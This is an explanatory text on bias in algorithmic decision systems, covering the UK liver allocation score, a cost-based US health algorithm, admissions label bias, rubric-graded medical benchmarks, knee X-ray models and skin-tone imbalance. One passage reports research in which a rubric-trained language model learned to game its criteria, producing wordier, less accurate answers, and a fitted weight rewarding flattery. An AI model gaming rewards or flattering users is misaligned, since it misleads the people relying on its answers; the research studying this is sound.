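With a five-year limit, the older patient gains twice as much as the younger one and gets the liver, but with no limit the younger patient gains almost three times as much as the older one. Both sets of predictions are perfectly accurate because the example fixes how long each patient will live.

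In this example the order changes only when the limit exceeds 14 years. The older patient's gain stops growing at 11 years, and the younger patient's gain must exceed that after 3 years are subtracted for survival without a transplant. Extending the follow-up from five years to ten would not have changed the order. To count several decades of life, the developers would have had to extrapolate well beyond their data, and the ranking would have depended heavily on their assumptions about the distant future. Their choice of five years avoided that uncertainty but removed most of the years that a young patient stood to gain.

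The five-year limit is biased against young adults by the standard of gaining life-years, which was part of the agency's stated purpose. The example does not establish that the 30-year-old ought to receive the liver, because the 65-year-old has the better claim if the purpose is to rescue whoever will die soonest.

### How much sicker younger patients had to be

The two age groups in the Edinburgh data were equally ill by three standard measures of liver disease. Both had a median score of 56 on the British measure, UKELD, which doctors calculate from blood tests. A patient normally needs at least 49 to join the waiting list. The researchers found that some older patients would probably have been offered a liver even with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients would have needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. The American and Eurotransplant allocation systems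 did not favour patients by age.

The predicted difference between 263 and 861 days could be real despite the equal blood results, because a younger body may withstand the same degree of liver failure for longer. But the researchers warned that the short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might have made the predictions less accurate. If the model overestimates how long young patients can wait, they lose priority because of that error as well as the five-year limit.

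In November 2023 the *Financial Times* published an investigation into the score. The investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who, as Narayanan and colleagues recount, learned of the score by accident. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. Her liver doctors knew little about it. There was no appeals process, and doctors could not override the score. Meredith worked out how it treated age by using a web calculator built by a team under the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison. She could see how the score changed with the inputs without needing to understand the equations.

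Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures support a weaker claim, that many younger patients had to become much sicker than older ones to have a good chance of an offer.

### The warning and the developers' defence

A patient group identified the problem in 2015, three years before the score came into use. In its response to the official consultation, which Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, the group explained that a five-year limit "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. Children and small adults had national priority for small livers, but other young adults would have to compete with everyone else. The group also objected that the model gave no extra weight to the years lost when a young person died, or to the effect of a long wait on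 someone who had yet to build a career or start a family.

The developers nevertheless kept the limit in the 2018 version and the 2022 update. Narayanan and colleagues could find no clear explanation, but suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect was. They note that the developers' 2024 paper lists the limit among the score's weaknesses without mentioning that it lowers the priority of younger patients. Public information about the scheme focused on the 28 inputs, which may have encouraged people to look for bias there. Removing age from the inputs would not have added the years beyond the limit to the target.

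The developers defend the scheme by saying it did what they designed it to do. Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, that patients survived longer from the day they joined the list, and that survival after transplants did not worsen. The share of livers going to older rather than younger patients rose, and death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups. People who think a fair system should give everyone on the list the same chance of surviving the wait would see this as a considerable achievement.

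Later figures are less impressive. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, in the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the years since, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. The scheme has therefore not done better than the old system in every year, although the pandemic disrupted part of this period.

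It is also hard to know how much of the early improvement came from the score, because the agency switched from regional to national allocation on the same day. National allocation would have helped very ill patients in regions with few livers. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change, better measurement of need, or both reduced deaths. Comparing the years before and after 2018 cannot separate these causes. The fall in deaths also does not settle the complaint about age, because deaths on the waiting list do not measure the years of life that each transplant adds.

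### The error about cancer

The score also had an error unrelated to the five-year limit. The developers had fitted separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, using different data sources. When researchers entered the same patient twice, changing only whether the patient had cancer, the score predicted longer survival without a transplant for the version with cancer. This made the patient's need for a transplant, and the benefit from one, appear smaller. During the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension in the pandemic, the score rarely allocated livers to cancer patients.

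Reading the pneumonia model's rules was enough to expose its asthma error. The liver models were also readable, but each could look sensible alone, and the absurd result appeared only when somebody ran comparable patients through both. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients in the cancer data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. That might explain the pattern, but it would not justify raising a particular person's predicted survival because they have a tumour.

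NHS Blood and Transplant's monitoring committee noticed the low number of offers to cancer patients. The agency's 2020 paper for its liver advisers, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, mentions the committee's concern and the need to update the models, which dated from 2014. The agency introduced new estimates on 4 October 2022. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), published in *The Lancet*, then drew attention to the original error. A reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues cites a reply in which Raj and colleagues defended the score, arguing that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could be a reason to give some cancer patients lower priority, but it concerns survival after a transplant, whereas the implausible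 predictions were about survival without one.

Re-estimating a model can correct a faulty prediction about cancer but not the five-year limit, because new estimates of the same target still exclude everything after year five. The committee could also detect the cancer problem by counting offers, but to recognise the age problem as a bias, it would have had to ask what the score was supposed to measure.

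### The 2025 review

By 2025 the agency was reviewing the whole scheme. Seven patient organisations submitted a joint response, published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They repeated the 2015 warning and pointed out that longer follow-up data now existed, which weakened the original reason for the five-year limit. They also wanted the agency to count quality of life.

Omitting quality of life also affects some groups more than others. A score that measures only survival gives patients no priority for their suffering. People with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties, can be very unwell for years without being likely to die soon. One patient in the joint response waited more than three years, had to stop working, and described the time as "existing" rather than living. Another, who received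 a transplant at 27, had planned to end their life if things got any worse.

The review committee presented draft recommendations to patients and charities in September 2025. According to *NLOS*, PSC Support's response to the draft, the committee wanted a simpler score based on need that also accounted for quality of life and additional clinical factors. It did not want age to enter the new score as an unadjusted variable. The draft also proposed an appeals process and a calculator for people to work out their priority. The committee acknowledged that nobody had a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose.

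These proposals go further than lengthening the follow-up. A score based on need would not predict how long someone will live after a transplant, so it would not have to count a young patient's later decades. But it would give up the aim of maximising life-years. The rule about age matters because a score that ranked people only by their risk of dying without a transplant could still favour older patients. Narayanan and colleagues are sceptical about deleting age from the inputs. They would prefer better data, or a mathematical constraint that keeps the ages of recipients roughly in line with a distribution that society considers fair.

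The review has finished, according to the December 2025 and January 2026 issue of the agency's newsletter, *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025). Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford were to lead the implementation, but the announcement gave no date for it. Rowe appears to be the liver specialist who co-wrote the 2023 letter about the score's implausible results.

### Health costs in place of health needs

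The liver score leaves out future years of life, while a widely used American algorithm left out illness that patients already had, because it measured their need for care by what their care cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at a large academic hospital, which used it to find patients for a programme that offered extra help to people with complex health needs. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year from insurance records, without using race as an input.

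The algorithm predicted costs similarly well for Black and white patients, in that those with the same score went on to have about the same costs. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, which only the top 3% of scores exceeded, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The problem description omitted illness that did not lead to spending. Black patients with the same number of chronic conditions as white patients cost about $1,800 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to obstacles such as difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. The algorithm correctly predicted that this lower spending would continue, and the hospital interpreted the prediction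 as lower need.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation that compared white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it. Whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two, and they continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Training the algorithm on a better target would not have achieved as much. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained new models on the same inputs with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

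Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share without adding race to the inputs or collecting new kinds of information about patients. The developer also worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost. With that target, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score fell by 84%. Counting chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need because the records include only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, but it is a better measure than cost.

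Cost was a plausible choice because it is easy to obtain and sick people generally cost more. An insurer could use the same model to predict its spending with no gap between construct and target. The bias arose because the hospital used it to decide who needed help. Before anyone can check a target for bias, the people who will use the score have to say what they intend to do with it.

### Consulting the people affected

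People who live with a disease often know which parts of it an algorithm's target leaves out. The 2015 patient group saw what five years would mean to a young adult, and the patients in the 2025 review could describe a wait that survival statistics do not capture. Public consultation lets such people correct the problem description before a system is used.

The best-known example is the US system for allocating kidneys, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). The old system relied heavily on time spent on the waiting list. In the 2000s, a committee of transplant specialists proposed ranking patients largely by how many years of life a transplant would add. Unlike the UK liver score, this formula would have counted a young patient's later decades, and older patients would have received fewer kidneys. At public hearings, patients and others objected that this was unfair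 to older people, who might already have waited for years. The committee abandoned the formula. It later considered matching most kidneys to recipients close to the donor's age, but dropped that plan after federal officials raised concerns about age discrimination.

The system that began in December 2014 was a compromise. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of adult patients with the longest predicted survival, and waiting time still matters a great deal for the rest. The designers also began counting waiting time from the day a patient started dialysis, even if a doctor did not put the patient on the transplant list until much later. This helped people with poor access to specialists, including many Black patients, who had lost years of priority because they were referred late.

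American patients objected to counting all the life-years, while British patients objected to counting only five years of them. Both groups understood the mathematics but disagreed with the designers, and to some extent with each other, about how far a transplant system should favour people with more life ahead of them. Clinical experience can help estimate how many years a patient will gain, but it cannot determine how much those years should count against another patient's immediate danger. Trivedi reported that British patients thought the age bias especially unfair because younger people are more often born with liver disease or develop it in childhood, while older people more often develop it through drinking or other habits. Neither kind of score takes this into account. Narayanan and colleagues, who reject many predictive systems altogether, complain that calculating total benefit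 is convenient and that a health service can adopt it as an ethical principle without the public's agreement. They do not say that a score should reflect judgements like the British patients'.

Participation in the American case took about a decade. Narayanan and colleagues point out that a far worse system stayed in use in the meantime, so the delay harmed patients who might have benefited from an earlier reform. Consultation also does not replace measurement. People at a hearing can point out that a rule ignores late referral, but somebody still has to calculate how many patients this affects and how a different rule would affect everyone else.

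The British consultation produced a correct warning, but the score did not change. One likely reason is that the warning concerned who would gain and lose, while the developers were choosing between models by total deaths and total years of life. A model can improve both totals even if young adults do worse. The patient group also had no alternative data to offer, and accepting its argument would have meant either extrapolating or reconsidering the choice of benefit as the goal. But the developers could easily have checked whether the group was right. They already had models that could score the same patient at 30 and at 65, and their simulation could have reported results by age. A consultation is more likely to expose a faulty target if the organisers have to run such a test in response to a specific warning, publish the result, and explain their decision.

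Pressure can also change a system that is already in use. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that in December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant said it would give children much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts from the following week. Doctors and families had protested that children were waiting five times as long as adults. Under the old rules, children came behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over.

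Even a warning that the experts accept may have no effect for years. PSC Support complained in September 2025 that adjustments to the liver scheme agreed by the agency's advisers had still not been made after more than five years. It asked for the new scheme to have adequate funding and computer systems that staff could change.

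## Expert judgements used as training labels

A developer can choose the right target and still train the model on wrong labels. The hospital that used cost as a measure of need had the opposite problem, because its bills were accurate but didn't measure need. When a model learns from radiologists' grades or admissions officers' scores, the target may be right, but each label is somebody's judgement, and usually nobody knows how accurate it is.

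Developers often train on expert judgements because they have no other labels. Success in a job has no agreed definition, and an employer observes it only in the people it hired. A city that screens welfare applications, as Amsterdam tried to do, has to rely on caseworkers' conclusions about earlier ones. Where a more direct label exists, it can be much harder to get. According to slides published by the US National Academies, every hospital's image archive holds X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays with a record of the patient's pain are hard to find.

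A model fitted to labels learns, roughly, to predict the average label of people with the same inputs. Random mistakes by the experts mostly cancel out in that average, so the model can be more consistent than the experts. But if the experts regularly score one group a point too high, the extra point stays in the average, and the model reproduces it to the extent that its inputs distinguish the groups. This is label bias, in which the recorded answers are wrong in different ways for different groups. As with the pneumonia model's rule about asthma, testing on more cases from the same source will not expose the error.

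### A known bias added to admissions scores

To measure label bias one needs the truth, which is normally what is missing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, got around this by adding the bias themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions round. Admissions officers had given each applicant between 4 and 20 points, and most applicants had between 10 and 17. For the purposes of the experiment, the researchers treated these scores as correct. They then made a second, biased set of labels:

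biased score = true score + Z for men, and true score − Z for women

Z is a random number with mean b. The researchers varied b from 0, which gives men no advantage, to 2.5, which puts a man an average of 5 points ahead of a woman with the same true score.

The researchers converted each applicant's CV, essays, letters of recommendation and transcripts into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a document for use in a statistical model. They left out gender and the other explicit demographic fields, but the embeddings still predicted gender with an AUC of 99.6%. This means that a model given one man's application and one woman's would almost always identify correctly which was which. This is not very surprising, since the documents still contained names and pronouns.

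The researchers measured the resulting models' bias with a method from hiring studies, in which employers receive identical applications under different names. In a well-known American experiment, applicants called Lakisha or Jamal got fewer replies than applicants called Emily or Greg. Isley and colleagues used language models to produce a man's and a woman's version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and details such as membership of a fraternity. They defined a model's bias as the average difference between its predictions for the two versions.

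### How label bias reaches the model

With biased labels, the best available prediction is the true score expected for an applicant with those inputs, plus the label error expected for such an applicant. The model has no field for gender, so the expected error is a weighted average:

expected error = π × (men's average error) + (1 − π) × (women's average error)

Here π is the probability, judging from the inputs, that the applicant is a man. Presenting the same application as a man's instead of a woman's raises π, which moves the expected error towards the men's figure. Averaging this change over all applications gives the result that Isley and colleagues proved:

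bias(ν) = bias(μ) + (E[B | man] − E[B | woman]) × E[π(man's version) − π(woman's version)]

B is the label error, E is an average, ν is a model trained on the biased labels, and μ is one trained on the true labels. The bias of a model trained on biased labels equals the bias it would have with true labels, plus the difference in label error between the groups multiplied by how strongly the inputs reveal group membership.

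In the admissions data, switching an application from the woman's version to the man's raised π by 0.91 on average. The bias with true labels was −0.64, a small disadvantage for men. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following predictions.

| Men's advantage b | Difference in label error (2b) | Bias passed on (2b × 0.91) | Total bias of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.64 |
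| 1 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 4.55 | 3.91 |

The bias the researchers measured broadly followed the formula. They also simulated a programme that admits the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions. As b increased, the share of women in the class fell, reaching practically zero at b = 2.5. The class's average true score also fell, because less qualified men displaced better qualified women.

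Because the formula multiplies the two quantities, badly biased labels do little harm by this measure if the inputs barely reveal the group. With a different embedding model, switching versions raised π by 0.67 instead of 0.91, and the trained models inherited correspondingly less of the bias. The formula assumes that the label error depends only on gender. But real evaluators might, for example, mark women down in engineering and not in social work, and a model could then learn part of the error from the applicant's field.

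### Bias from a missing feature

Models trained on scores without any added bias still had a bias of −0.64. This estimate is imprecise (give or take 0.56), but Isley and colleagues show how such a bias can arise even when every label is correct.

Suppose officers rightly award 2 points for public service, which 60% of women but only 40% of men have done. If the model's inputs reveal gender but not public service, its most accurate prediction uses gender as a proxy, adding 1.2 points for a woman (60% of 2) and 0.8 for a man. Changing the name on an application from a man's to a woman's then raises the prediction by 0.4 points, even though the officers treated men and women with the same record alike.

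For a model that adds up weighted features, the general result is

bias = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + … + sₚαₚ

where s is how much a feature changes on average when the application switches from the woman's to the man's version, and α is the weight of that feature in the model. A feature contributes to bias only if it both changes with the presentation of gender and helps to predict the score.

This seems to have happened in the admissions data, where the embeddings probably missed something relevant. When the researchers added more information about applicants' academic records, the bias against men almost disappeared. After they adjusted for everything the officers said they looked for, the officers' scores for men and women differed by 0.17 points, which was not statistically significant.

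The same mechanism may explain why an experimental hiring algorithm at Amazon penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Isley and colleagues point out that a model could behave this way if it lacked some job-relevant information correlated with gender, although people usually blame the company's past hiring decisions. If missing information was the cause, correcting the labels would not supply it.

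### Replacing the text with experts' criteria

Isley and colleagues tried removing the signs of gender from the documents, for example by replacing "he" with "they", but models could still predict gender from the embeddings of the redacted text with an AUC of 81.3%. They also tried averaging the predictions for a male and a female version of each applicant. This guarantees zero bias by their measure, but it admitted far fewer women than their preferred method. The original model had slightly favoured women because gender was a proxy for qualifications missing from its inputs, and averaging removed that advantage without adding the missing information.

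The method the researchers recommend starts from what experts consider relevant. Working with the admissions staff, they drew up 396 criteria from the programme's scoring guide. Of these, 335 concern transcripts, such as grades in particular courses, while 39 concern letters of recommendation, 14 essays and 8 CVs. The researchers also watched officers at work, and when an early model's output differed sharply from an officer's judgement, they asked what information the model had missed. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series then scored every application on every criterion, and an ordinary statistical model learned from the labels how much weight to give each criterion.

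Models using these scores had almost no bias by the researchers' measure, however large the advantage added for men. The classes they selected were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores. The criteria predicted gender slightly (AUC 61.7%), presumably because men and women differ somewhat in things like the courses they take, but changing a person's name or pronouns does not change their calculus grade.

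Adding the embeddings to the criteria made the models better at predicting the biased labels and worse at predicting the true scores. A developer who judged the models by ordinary test accuracy would therefore have chosen the wrong one. The embeddings added little information about merit beyond the criteria, but they helped the models identify who had received the unfair points.

The test somewhat favoured the criteria, because the same officers supplied both the criteria and the scores treated as correct. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the test with first-year grades in quantitative courses, which depend less on the officers' opinions. Models using the criteria again selected stronger students than models using embeddings, but only people who had enrolled had such grades, so the second test could not include anyone the officers had turned down.

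The method also relies on the language model to apply the criteria evenly. Most criterion scores barely changed when the researchers switched an applicant's gender, but some changed detectably, and the researchers did not test a language model from another developer. The method also cannot correct bias in the documents. Several criteria measure how strongly a recommender endorses the applicant. If recommenders praise men more warmly than equally good women, the scores will reproduce the difference, and switching names and pronouns will not reveal it.

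Leaving out group membership would sometimes be a mistake. Isley and colleagues mention policies meant to correct past exclusion and medical risks that differ between groups. Their evidence also comes from a single master's programme, although the formula does not depend on the setting.

### When the criteria are skewed

In one test, Isley and colleagues added points for graduates in business, economics and engineering, most of whom were men, instead of adding points for men directly. The models based on criteria still gave the same application nearly the same prediction under a man's and a woman's name, and they admitted more women than the embedding models did. But the true scores of the classes they admitted fell as the advantage grew, and eventually dropped below those of the embedding models' classes. The applicant's major was one of the criteria, so the model could learn to overvalue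 it. When experts list a feature as relevant, it stays in the model even if past decisions gave it too much weight.

Developers of language models now use expert-written criteria on a much larger scale. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests answers to health questions. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, each of which adds or subtracts points. A language model grades the answers and agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

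*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether an answer met a criterion. Differences in how strict physicians generally were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so replacing a few strict graders would hardly reduce disagreement. Disagreement was more likely when the conversation lacked necessary context, but no more likely when the medicine was uncertain. Some projects cannot measure disagreement at all. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), only one expert scored each answer, so the quality of the answer cannot be separated from that expert's taste.

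Experts who share an assumption will agree, so even perfect agreement would not rule out bias. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, looked for assumptions about the patient's country. Japanese physicians adapted the criteria for 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine, for instance by changing a foreign ambulance number to 119 and American blood pressure categories to Japanese ones. The researchers then graded 18 language models with the adapted criteria and with a plain translation. Of the criteria whose wording had changed, 17.7% gave a different verdict, compared with 7.3% when the researchers simply repeated the grading. The translated criteria could deny credit for advice that was right for a patient in Japan, or penalise it.

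The ranking of the models stayed much the same, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have noticed little. The problem is probably not confined to HealthBench. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) uses 184 criteria written by clinicians and acknowledges that these criteria rely mostly on British and American guidance, which may not suit other health systems.

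Skewed criteria do more damage when developers use them for training as well as grading, because training then pushes the model towards answers that score well on them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on medical questions with computer-generated criteria. They then had three leading models compare its answers with those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained version for 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the earlier version for 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

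About 90% of the points in those criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer could mislead. HealthBench, which physicians wrote, has a milder imbalance of 76% to 22.5%. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) also found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that models favour qualities that many criteria cover, sometimes at the expense of others. These experiments measured the quality of answers, not differences between groups of patients. But an omission becomes a group bias if it matters more to some people than others, as with the years of life missing from the liver score.

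Written criteria at least make some of these problems visible. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) applied the admissions idea to language models. No specialists helped write the criteria, which a language model drew up from principles published by the AI company Anthropic. In one experiment, the researchers added gender stereotypes to the labels for a job-recommendation task. Models trained with a conventional reward, learned directly from the labels, became more stereotyped, while those trained through the criteria changed little. In a separate experiment, one fitted weight rewarded flattery of the user, contrary to the principles. The researchers could see and change that weight, but they could not have done so for a behaviour that the criteria left out.

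Other researchers want each criterion to have a documented justification. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted criteria without a transparent reason. It derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), fourteen clinicians in China linked every medical claim to a source, and none could settle a dispute about a criterion if they had a direct conflict of interest over it. These safeguards should catch personal opinions and commercial interests, but they will not catch a mistake in the medical literature itself.

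### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

Radiologists commonly rate knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 for a healthy joint to 4 for severe disease. Its makers developed it in the 1950s on white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade. Earlier researchers attributed the additional pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress. Another possible explanation is that the grade doesn't reflect some of the damage that causes pain.

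Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested this by changing the label. They trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from knee X-rays. The scores came from a questionnaire and ran from 0 to 100, with lower numbers meaning more pain. The data covered 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers kept 1,295 of them out of the training data and based the results only on this group.

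They then measured the difference in pain between groups before and after adjusting for knee severity, as scored by either radiologists or the network. If a severity measure captures the physical causes of the difference, adjusting for it should shrink the difference.

| Difference in average pain score | Unadjusted | Adjusted for radiologists' grade | Adjusted for network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
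| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

The network's score accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial difference as the radiologists' grade did. Both estimates are considerably uncertain, but their plausible ranges are far apart, at 33% to 56% for the network and 3% to 16% for the grade. More than half of the difference remained unexplained, and may come from causes outside the knee or from damage that the network also missed.

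Patients' reports can contain label bias too. If stress makes Black patients' pain worse, and the X-ray somehow reveals race, the network could have learned to predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any damage. The admissions formula describes this route. Pierson and colleagues therefore accounted for race, income and education, and found that the network's score still predicted pain, only slightly less strongly. Within each group, it also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did.

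The composition of the training data also mattered. When the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial difference as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse samples averaged 4.9 times as much.

A developer who had trained a network on the radiologists' grades would have seen no sign of a problem. Pierson and colleagues trained one to check their methods, and it explained 87% of the variation in the grades. By the usual standard, it was a far better model than the network that predicted pain, which explained only 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades.

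Because these figures are low, nobody should use the network to decide whether a particular patient's pain is real. It may be more useful for deciding whom to consider for surgery. Guidelines for knee replacement do not require a severe grade, but patients with higher grades are more likely to get the operation. In a simulation that required both severe pain and severe arthritis, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified under the radiologists' grade and 22% under the network's score. The total number of knees counted as severe was the same under both. The researchers could not observe how surgeons decide or test whether the additional patients would benefit. They also could not identify which features of the X-rays the network used, so radiologists cannot yet learn to look for them.

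### Choosing where the labels come from

Pierson and colleagues still used the radiologists' judgements. They trained the network to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had marked, as well as the patient's pain, and this steered it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. Expert labels can therefore direct a model's attention while the answer comes from another source. The admissions criteria also directed the model to relevant information, but the answer still came from the officers, which is why the test with college majors went wrong.

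An expert's judgement is a good label when it is what the designers want to know, such as whether a medical answer follows the national guideline. It can also be good enough when the experts' errors are mostly random, because several independent opinions on each case will reduce them. More opinions of the same kind do not reduce an error that the experts share, so a second radiologist reading the knees on the same scale would not have corrected an error that came from the scale.

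When an outcome can be measured without relying on the expert's judgement, as pain can, designers should collect that measure for at least a sample of cases. They can then check whether it differs between groups among people with the same expert label. A difference does not show whether the label or the other measure is wrong. Researchers had known for years that Black patients reported more pain than other patients with the same grade, but most questioned whether the pain had a physical origin before they questioned the grade. A model trained on patients' reported pain later showed that the X-rays contained information the grade had missed.

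Outcomes also have defects as labels. The asthma patients' survival depended on the treatment they had received, and a university has no grades for the applicants it rejected. An admissions office could ask several officers to score the same applications with and without names to find out whether a name changes the score. This test would not reveal that the officers all overvalue economics degrees, because their scores would agree in both versions.

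## Training samples that misrepresent the people affected

Even when a model has a sensible target and correct labels, its training data can misrepresent the people it affects. The data may include too few cases from one group, or cover only people whom an official chose to examine. The recorded features may also predict the outcome less well in one group than in another. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes only a shortage of cases, though developers often propose it for all three problems.

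### Too few cases

In 2016, researchers in Heidelberg trained a neural network to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, on more than 100,000 photographs. In a test, it detected 95% of melanomas, while 58 dermatologists detected 88.9%. *Is AI Subject to Human Biases?* (Dutchen, 2019) reports that over 95% of the training images showed white skin, so the result could not show how well the network would work on darker skin.

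Image collections are still skewed toward lighter skin. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) analyses 17,728 images from ISIC, an international archive that many developers use. The two darkest of six skin types made up 7.94% of the images. They included 223 melanomas, compared with 2,937 for the four lighter types. These counts are uncertain because a program estimated skin type from the images. Of the 223 melanomas, it assigned 8 to brown skin and 215 to the darkest type, an odd split that lighting might partly explain.

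Patel Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) measured diagnostic errors by skin type in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*. They gave ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. A later review, *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, reports the share of melanomas that the model recognised.

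| Skin type | True positive rate for melanoma | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| I–II (lightest) | 100% | 57–100% |
| III–IV | 29% | 8–64% |
| V–VI (darkest) | 43% | 16–75% |

The intervals are very wide, consistent with results of 5 melanomas out of 5, 2 out of 7 and 3 out of 7, so the test itself had too few cases. The difference in overall accuracy is better supported. Accuracy was 71% for the lightest skin (interval 62–78%) and 42% for the darkest (30–54%). OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training images, so a shortage of dark skin among them is a plausible but unestablished cause.

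*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pools earlier results, also reports an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin and attributes the gap to unbalanced training data. But apparent differences between groups may also come from the mix of lesions, their place on the body or the way clinics took the images, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026). *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports that some racial differences in error rates on chest X-rays shrank when researchers resampled the test patients to account for age and disease prevalence.

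*An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation* (2025) examined how the racial mix of training data affects models that outline the prostate in MRI scans. The researchers varied the share of Black patients in the training data and tested each model on the same 32 matched pairs of Black and white patients. The model trained only on white patients was significantly more accurate for white patients. Models trained on mixed data showed no significant difference between the groups, and an equal mix gave the best results for both. Results for Black patients also became more consistent as their share of the training data rose. With 32 pairs, though, the test could easily have missed a small remaining difference.

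Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) found in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* that balancing the training data did less to even out accuracy across age groups than between the sexes. They trained models on ISIC images with seven mixes of men and women, and tested them on equal numbers of each. When at least 75% of the training patients were men, the models did better on men. With a balanced or mostly female set, the basic model did about equally well on both sexes, and it favoured women only when the set contained no men. The models were most accurate for patients aged 50 or under, even when those patients made up only 5% of the training data. The training set weighted towards older patients was about half the size of the one weighted towards younger patients, which complicates that comparison, but the age groups ranked in the same order with the balanced set.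 Older skin may be harder to classify from a picture.

Developers can also balance a sample by discarding cases from the largest group, but this adds no information about the other groups. *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* (2025) tested this approach by removing white patients. This did not fully close the gap for Hispanic patients, though that gap was small and not statistically significant in the study's data.

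### Records of people someone chose to examine

A group can also have too many cases on record because investigators checked its members more often. Suppose a benefits agency deals with two groups of 10,000 people each, and 5% of each group commit fraud. Its investigators suspect group A and direct 900 of their 1,000 checks at it. They choose people at random within each group, and every check is accurate.

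| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People committing fraud | 500 | 500 |
| Checks | 900 | 100 |
| Fraud cases on record | 45 | 5 |
| Cases per check | 5% | 5% |
| Cases per person in the group | 0.45% | 0.05% |

The records contain nine times as many cases from group A, which seems to confirm the investigators' suspicion. A model will learn the same pattern if its developers label everyone without a recorded case as honest, because the rates in the training data are then 0.45% for group A and 0.05% for the other group. If they train it only on the 1,000 people whom investigators checked, the rate is 5% in both groups. Even with correct records, then, whether the model is biased depends on how the developers treat people nobody checked.

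The error can sustain itself. If the agency divides next year's checks in proportion to the cases it found, group A will again get 900 checks, and the agency will again find about 45 cases there. If it sends all 1,000 checks to group A because that group had more cases, it will find about 50 there and none in group B, and the records will look even more conclusive.

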